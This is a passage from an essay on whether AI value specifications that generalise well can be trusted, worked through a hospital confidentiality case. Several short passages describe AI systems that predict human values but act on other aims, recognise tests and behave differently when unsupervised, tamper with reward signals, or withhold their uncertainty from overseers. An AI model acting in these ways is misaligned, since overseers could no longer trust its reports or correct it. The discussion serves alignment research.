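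The same evidence also counts against relying on judgement. If a model can learn something from training that nobody intended, a developer who has given it wide discretion may not find out until it meets an unusual case. With a fixed rule, anyone can check whether the model has complied. Delphi Hybrid is a modest precedent for Anthropic's compromise, because its explicit rules improved results in extreme situations and slightly worsened them in ordinary ones. But those rules operated outside the trained model, whereas Claude has to learn even its absolute prohibitions through training.

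### Asking where a value applies

Developers can also ask people directly how far their values extend, so that a model has less to infer. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed a method for this called Moral Graph Elicitation. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, who each chose one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January had used.

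A chatbot interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to when replying. It steered them away from slogans and towards what mattered in their own choices. Someone who began with "abortion is murder" might end by describing how to help the girl find people with more experience of life. The software wrote up each value as a card listing what a person with that value pays attention to.

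Participants then read short stories, written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. They said whether each person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers recorded a link from the first value to the second, marking the second as wiser in that context. This produced a network of 85 values and 100 links. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method first developed for web pages, which also counts indirect support. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D gains from both judgements.

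A link records where one value should give way to another, which the eight verdicts from the nursing panel left out. It doesn't imply that the first value should give way everywhere. The participants largely approved of the outcome, since 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

Klingefjord and colleagues also checked whether the values applied beyond the question that prompted them. They showed participants a mix of values from their own question and the other two questions, and asked which would be wise to use. Participants chose values from their own question 38.2 per cent of the time and values from the other questions 38.3 per cent. If the values had been tied to their original questions, the first figure should have been higher.

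The test was easier than it looks because the software had already selected the values participants saw. It started from popular and recent values and kept the six closest in meaning to the participant's own, so a value that made sense only for the homework question would rarely have been shown to someone thinking about the abortion question. The new case also came from the same three questions. The researchers acknowledge that the network may be a poor guide to situations unlike any that people have faced, and that some values suitable for a human adviser may not suit a machine.

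GPT-4's stories may also have swayed the participants, since a well-told story can make almost any change of mind look like progress. The researchers say they don't yet know how much this mattered. They had not trained a model on the network when they published, so the study is about what people endorse, not how a model behaves.

Using the network in a new conversation also requires judging which recorded context is similar. The software describes the situation in a few words and looks for a similar description among the recorded contexts. If the hospital had asked its nurses which values apply "when a patient has threatened someone", the nurse's question would match that description whether it was about her brother or a stranger. Her colleagues' answers would help her only if the hospital had asked about relatives separately.

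## Whether generalising well makes a value specification trustworthy

Suppose the hospital wants an AI system to answer requests for patients' information by itself, at night, when nobody is there to check. The developer reports that its specification agreed with experienced nurses on 300 cases it had never seen. The hospital's managers would like to conclude that they can trust the system, and their argument runs as follows:

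1. The nurses' example judgements are sound.
2. The specification matches the nurses' judgements on cases outside its training.
3. The cases that the system will meet resemble those cases.
4. The system acts on the specification.
5. Therefore, the managers can trust the system.

The developer's test is directly relevant only to the second premise. The conclusion is also vague, because the managers may want to know in advance what the system will do, to get the verdicts the nurses would have given, or to get the right verdicts.

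### Sound judgements and consistent prejudices

Suppose a panel believes that anyone with a psychiatric history is dangerous. It ignores whether anyone is really in danger, permits disclosure if the patient has such a history or consents, or if the law requires it, and forbids it otherwise. The developer's procedure receives only columns of yes and no, and the only change is that the first column now records psychiatric history instead of danger. The procedure therefore reaches the same weights as before and passes the same held-out tests. A perfect score doesn't show whether the panel is sound or consistently prejudiced.

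Pooling the verdicts of many judges removes some errors. If nine nurses are each right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. A specification fitted to their pooled verdicts could be more accurate than any one of them. But if all nine share the belief about psychiatric patients, the majority verdict will reflect it too, and fitting the specification to more of their verdicts will only make it reproduce their prejudice more accurately.

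In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider a source of error that nearly all human judges may share. *Evolutionary debunking arguments* combine the claims that natural selection shaped our values and that it does not track moral truth. Dale and Saad adapt an illustration from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she once swallowed a pill designed to make her believe it. Her belief may still be true, but she no longer has any reason to hold it.

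Some of these arguments are local and target particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species. Others are global and target every moral value. A global argument would leave developers with nothing to aim at. They could not even tell a system to follow the true moral theory, since choosing that aim is also a moral judgement. Dale and Saad think global arguments are the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs. Local arguments are easier to handle, because developers can correct the affected judgements or keep the system away from decisions that depend on them.

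These arguments depend on the claim that the process behind a value would have produced it whether or not it was correct. This is a stronger claim than that the value has a history, which is true of every value. It is plausible for the nurse's loyalty to her brother, since natural selection favours protecting relatives. But natural selection also favours cooperating with neighbours, so anyone who uses evolution to dismiss her loyalty has to explain why it doesn't also discredit her concern for the neighbour. Anti-realists face these arguments too. If a person's own considered standards determine which of her beliefs are correct, a belief she would drop on learning where it came from is mistaken by those standards.

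Capable AI systems will also come across debunking arguments themselves, and a system that had passed every test might still change its values in response to a bad argument. Developers could train it on examples of good responses to such arguments, but it would have to generalise from those. Dale and Saad imagine a system that learns to reject favouritism towards humans on the grounds that it comes from tribal instincts. The system might go on to reject the importance of friends and family, which has a similar origin. Experts also disagree about which responses are good, so there is no agreed set of examples, whether the system learns by imitating people, by inferring their goals or from their feedback.

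Dale and Saad would rather a system changed its values too little than too much, because responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while responding correctly can't make a dangerous system safe. This caution seems right for powerful systems, but it also preserves whatever prejudices a system starts with. They therefore add that overseers must be able to correct the system.

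### What 300 correct answers show

Suppose that the 300 test cases were a random sample of the hospital's requests. If the specification gives the wrong verdict on a fraction *ε* of all requests, the chance that it makes no mistakes in the test is:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{300}$$

If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of a perfect score would be about 5 per cent, so a perfect score is fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower than 1 per cent. But it is poor evidence about rare kinds of case. If one request in 1,000 concerns a nurse's relative, and the specification gets every such request wrong, there is still a 74 per cent chance that none appeared in the test.

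The calculation also assumes that future cases will arrive in the same random way, but a planning system partly chooses its own cases. Suppose the specification wildly overrates one plan in 1,000. A system that picked plans at random would seldom act on one of these. A system that compares 5,000 plans and takes the highest-scoring has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one overrated plan, and will then choose it. This is a version of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimises for it. A system's choices resemble a random sample less as its search becomes more thorough.

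Developers can't avoid the problem by testing everything, because nobody can list all the uses and outputs of a general-purpose model (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*). People's behaviour also gives incomplete evidence of their values, because they care about far more than they ever get to demonstrate. An AI system must predict the rest from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

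### When the categories stop applying

Stuart Armstrong, whose work with Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal people's preferences, thinks that new cases can differ from old ones in a deeper way. People's values concern things in their model of the world. Someone who wants to save lives or make money cares about lives and money, not arrangements of atoms. The features in that model depend on what the person needs it for. A doctor out walking notices only whether a rock is in the way, while a geologist distinguishes many kinds of rock.

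Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when an agent's old model stops fitting and it moves to a new one, in which its old goals may no longer be well defined. Let *F* be the features of the old model, *Q* the probabilities it gives to their combinations, and *U* a value specification stated in terms of those features. The agent has to make this change:

$$(F,Q,U)\;\longrightarrow\;(F',Q',U')$$

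Observation helps to choose *F′* and *Q′*, because a better model makes better predictions, but it provides no similar test for *U′*. Armstrong's slides, *"Generalised" models*, follow physics from Aristotle's elements to Newton's forces and then quantum mechanics. Physicists could abandon the elements once they had something better. Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, contrasts them with a system that has to prevent human suffering. The system can't drop the idea of suffering just because its new model predicts events without it.

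The slides also mention a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Such a man could hold all three loyalties while Yugoslavia lasted. When it broke up, they came into conflict, and even if he had known every fact about the break-up, he would still have had to decide which loyalty to keep.

A hospital might face a similar problem if a program inferred from recordings of a patient's voice that she probably has early Parkinson's disease. She has told nobody, because she doesn't know. The nurses' code protects what patients tell them in confidence, but it isn't clear whether she has told them this, or whether she can agree to the disclosure of something she doesn't know. In the brother's case, the committee could fill in all four features and lacked only a verdict. Here it isn't clear how to fill them in, and learning more about the program won't help. The hospital could ask patients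 what they think, and their answers would be observations of a kind. But those answers would also be new judgements, and the hospital would still have to decide whose should count.

Armstrong distinguishes three ways in which an AI system might cope:

- In *naive* generalisation, the system goes on using its existing categories. One well-known image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because its training pictures showed wolves on snow.
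- In *guided* generalisation, people watch the system and correct it when it goes wrong.
- In *explicit* generalisation, the system itself has a reliable method for extending its concepts, as people do, and can manage without constant supervision.

His research programme aims to make systems generalise explicitly, in three stages. A system should first recognise when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters for values. Next it should work out which concepts apply, so that it can at least ask a person a good question. Finally it should reach a decision, then repeat the stages to criticise and improve that decision.

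To show why the second stage is hard, Armstrong retells the story of Plato defining man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holding up a plucked chicken. He gave Claude Fable 5 a disguised version, in which one listener grabs a small, pale, rather stupid "fellow" by the neck and says that he is not a real human. The model answered that the fellow was human. It mentioned Plato's chicken but did not consider that the fellow might be one. Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading, and most human readers would probably make the same mistake. But the example still shows how a false description can spoil sound reasoning.

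Stuart Armstrong believes that AI systems cannot be aligned, or made to act reliably in people's interests, without explicit generalisation. In guided generalisation, people keep supplying judgements that the system failed to reach by itself, and he sees no reason to expect the system to learn from them how to generalise before it learns, say, to deceive. Making systems more capable won't be enough either, because a system's goals don't necessarily change when its model of the world does. According to AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), if the model improves while the goals keep their original definitions, things will go "hideously wrong".

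The claim that explicit generalisation is necessary partly reflects how broadly Armstrong defines the problem. He counts Goodhart's law, systems that tamper with their own reward signals and inputs designed to fool a classifier as failures of value generalisation, so any method that dealt with them would count as progress. He concedes that treating these as one problem is a judgement call, and that the best test is to attempt the project. He is looking for funding to do so, probably through a company, and has not published his full method. He also expects the work to make AI systems more capable in general, which he argues is a reason to do it early, while they are weaker and easier to control.

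Readers of Armstrong's essays raised several objections. One argued that language models learn human values from human writing, and that these values extend to new situations about as far as people's own do. A model would then be uncertain where people are, which is perhaps all anyone should want. Another suggested that a system trained to describe scenes accurately would have recognised the chicken. Armstrong replied that self-driving cars still need human oversight because describing scenes is not a solved problem, and that every fix leaves new unfamiliar cases. He added that each side can read the evidence as confirming its own view. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in some cities, but only in selected areas and with staff on call, so they will not settle the argument.

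The reader who raised scene descriptions also asked how anyone could verify that a system's actions met its moral goals. Armstrong answered that a good theory of generalisation would let developers test, and to some extent prove, that a system extends human values at least as well as any human would. But the proof would need a standard for extending values well. It is hard to see what that standard would be where people disagree, as they might about the Parkinson's diagnosis.

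### Knowing what people value and acting on it

An AI system could predict the nurses' verdicts very accurately and still choose its actions on some other basis, just as a fraudster may understand what would comfort a lonely widow and use this to take her savings. This is another reason Armstrong wants explicit generalisation. If developers have a method for extending values, they can build it into a system's goals, rather than hoping that a system that can predict people's values will also act on them.

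The managers' test measured the system's verdicts, so they also need evidence about what it does. They could watch it at work, but they plan to leave it alone at night. We can treat "nobody is checking" as another feature of a case that, like kinship, never varied in training. The fourth premise then becomes an instance of the third. But a tester can add relatives to her test more easily than unsupervised cases, because she is supervising any case she examines. She can try to make the system believe it is alone, but a capable system may recognise the test. Dale and Saad compare such a system to a child in a strict religious home who keeps her doubts to herself until she can leave.

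In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that good behaviour is not enough, even when unsupervised, because it also matters what produces it. A table that lists the answer 2 beside "1+1" only imitates addition, whereas a calculator adds. He borrows a test for moral agency from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which is whether an agent responds to reasons. Such an agent recognises morally relevant features and would act differently if the reasons were different. Spizzirri claims that optimising a system towards a specification can produce only an imitation of this responsiveness, which will fail in unfamiliar conditions.

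The distinction between imitating and responding to reasons is a good one, but the claim about training goes too far. A pupil whose teacher only marks her answers may memorise the sums or learn to add, and the marks alone don't determine which. Training on human ratings might likewise produce a system that imitates or one that responds to reasons. The hospital could test for the difference by changing the reasons in a case while keeping most of the wording. If the neighbour is no longer in danger, for example, the verdict should change. Passing many such tests would make imitation less likely but could not rule it out.

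### Whether any fixed specification could be enough

Spizzirri argues more broadly that nobody can achieve robust alignment just by optimising a system towards a formal representation of values, such as a reward function, a written constitution or a learned model of preference. He calls alignment robust if a system keeps the same underlying commitments when it gains abilities, acquires tools or meets situations unlike its training. He grants that existing methods make systems more helpful and less harmful, but he thinks three problems, which make one another worse, limit what these methods can achieve.

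Facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose, but developers can respond by stating their moral assumptions openly. Spizzirri objects that this only moves the problem, but everyone faces that problem, including parents, who also rely on moral assumptions when they teach children. He prefers conditions in which a system develops values through interaction. However, facts about how a system developed its values do not establish that those values are good either, so somebody would still have to judge them.

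His second reason comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy share no common measure. A specification that gives every outcome a number puts all outcomes in a single order, which Berlin's view rules out. Spizzirri considers specifications that leave some options unranked, and replies that a system must still choose one of them when it acts. But a nurse who must choose between her patient's trust and a neighbour's safety can do so without claiming that one outweighs the other. A specification could also let a person choose between unranked options. Spizzirri answers that people can't decide every such case, which is a serious practical difficulty but doesn't make such a specification impossible.

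The third reason is the most persuasive and resembles Armstrong's model splintering. An AI system changes the world it operates in, and people's concepts change with it. Spizzirri describes an assistant trained to obtain users' consent before taking important actions. As it becomes part of their lives, they begin to approve things they would have refused before, because they trust it. The users have consented in the sense the developers had in mind, but perhaps not in the sense that matters now. People's values can change as well as their concepts. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, starts from Nicholas Rescher's older account, in which technology can lead a society to acquire values, abandon them or redistribute them among its members.

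Developers can update a specification, but Spizzirri says that this only turns a static trap into a moving one. How bad that is depends on whether people notice each problem before it does serious harm. New York's judges took 64 years to get from a ruling about a jar of poison to Cardozo's rule in a case about a car. An AI system could change much faster than manufacturing did, so it is reasonable to worry that updates will come too late, but this doesn't show that updating must fail.

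According to Spizzirri, solving any of the three problems requires solving the others. For example, learning values from data requires people's values to converge, but deciding how to weigh conflicting values requires moral grounds that data can't supply. This means that developers can't finish one part before starting the next, though they may still be able to improve the parts together, as people do when they adjust principles and judgements to each other. Spizzirri's description of success also needs explaining. He wants a system to keep the same commitments in new circumstances, but later says that a system whose values change in response to them is working correctly. Perhaps he means that its deepest commitments should stay fixed, in which case something has to specify which those are.

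Developers can also accept that every specification has limits and avoid relying on just one. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, start from the premise that every alignment technique may fail under some conditions. They examine *defence in depth*, which means using several techniques so that one may work when another doesn't. How much this helps depends on whether the techniques fail together. If three safeguards each miss a tenth of dangerous actions, and their failures are independent, only one dangerous action in 1,000 will get past all three. If they always miss the same actions, the second and third add nothing. Safeguards trained on the same nurses' verdicts would probably share many failures.

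### Stopping or asking

A robot that has only made coffee on a clear table can't tell from its training whether it may knock over a vase. Its examples are consistent with the vase being precious, worthless or something its owner wants broken. It could stop and ask instead of guessing. Asking is less ambitious than explicit generalisation, because the system only needs to notice that a case is unfamiliar. Armstrong agrees that his first stage would be useful without the others.

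Noticing an unfamiliar situation is difficult, however. In a video game called CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin, which during training always lies at the right-hand end of the level. The agent may learn to head for the right-hand wall instead. Tu Trinh and colleagues (2024) let agents ask a mentor for help when the coin was moved elsewhere. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did worse than simply asking for help when the level was taking too long. That rule suits a game in which mistaken agents wander about, but it would not work in the hospital, where telling a secret by mistake takes no longer than telling it correctly.

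A check for unfamiliar features would catch the brother's case, because no relative appeared in training. It might miss the Parkinson's case. If the system records only that nobody is in danger, the patient has not agreed, the law does not require disclosure and no relative is involved, the case looks ordinary. It is unusual because the patient doesn't know her own diagnosis, but the system has no column for that.

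Caution can make an agent safer with little loss of helpfulness. Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) found that language-model agents tend to continue even when there is danger. When the researchers told the agents that they could quit, and should do so unless they could rule out harmful consequences, safety rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell (2025) proved that, under their assumptions, the performance of an agent that can ask a mentor for help approaches the mentor's in the long run, while the agent asks less and less often. The proof shows only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor, so the hospital would still need a reason to trust the mentor.

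Stopping isn't always safe, though. If the nurse's brother means to attack his neighbour tonight, waiting until morning has the same effect as keeping his secret. Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, such as a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common sense, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. They acknowledge that this proposal assumes delay is less dangerous than action. They would test the parliament by presenting a fabricated debunking argument against the belief that early death is bad, then holding a vote on whether to kill an imaginary person for a slightly larger budget. One dissenting vote could prevent the killing, but it could also prevent a warning about the brother.

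Asking also has problems. A system that doesn't share its developers' aims could choose not to disclose its uncertainty. An honest one would still have to decide what to include in its question, and that choice can influence the answer even if everything it says is true. "May I repeat what a patient told me?" and "May I warn a man whose life is in danger?" could both describe the brother's case. Armstrong concludes that even asking well requires some value generalisation. That seems right, but asking imperfectly may be much safer than deciding alone.

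### Which kind of trust a test can support

Trust that a system will be predictable is the easiest kind to justify. The managers' test lets them expect particular verdicts on ordinary requests, provided the system behaves at night as it did in the test. A rule such as "never tell" would be more predictable, because anyone can work out its verdicts in advance. But it would be wrong in many cases, including some that the nurses find easy.

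The test also gives the managers reason to trust that the system will agree with the nurses, but only on requests like those in the sample. For the brother's threat, the managers have at best a prediction of what the nurses would say, which they could check by asking. The nurses may not yet have a view on the Parkinson's diagnosis, in which case there is nothing for the system to agree with.

To trust the system to be morally correct, the managers also need reasons from outside the test to think that the nurses judge well. These might be arguments about particular verdicts, complaints from psychiatric patients, or evidence about where the nurses' convictions came from. If there are such reasons, a specification that generalises well carries the nurses' sound judgements over to similar cases and may average out some of their separate mistakes, but it carries over their shared mistakes just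 as well.

The managers could therefore reasonably let the system handle the kinds of request they have tested, keep checking what it does, and have a nurse on call for relatives and for anything the system inferred that the patient never said. If the neighbour later asks why nobody warned him, the managers will need a reason that concerns him and the nurse's brother, because the system's agreement with the nurses about 300 other people would not answer his question.
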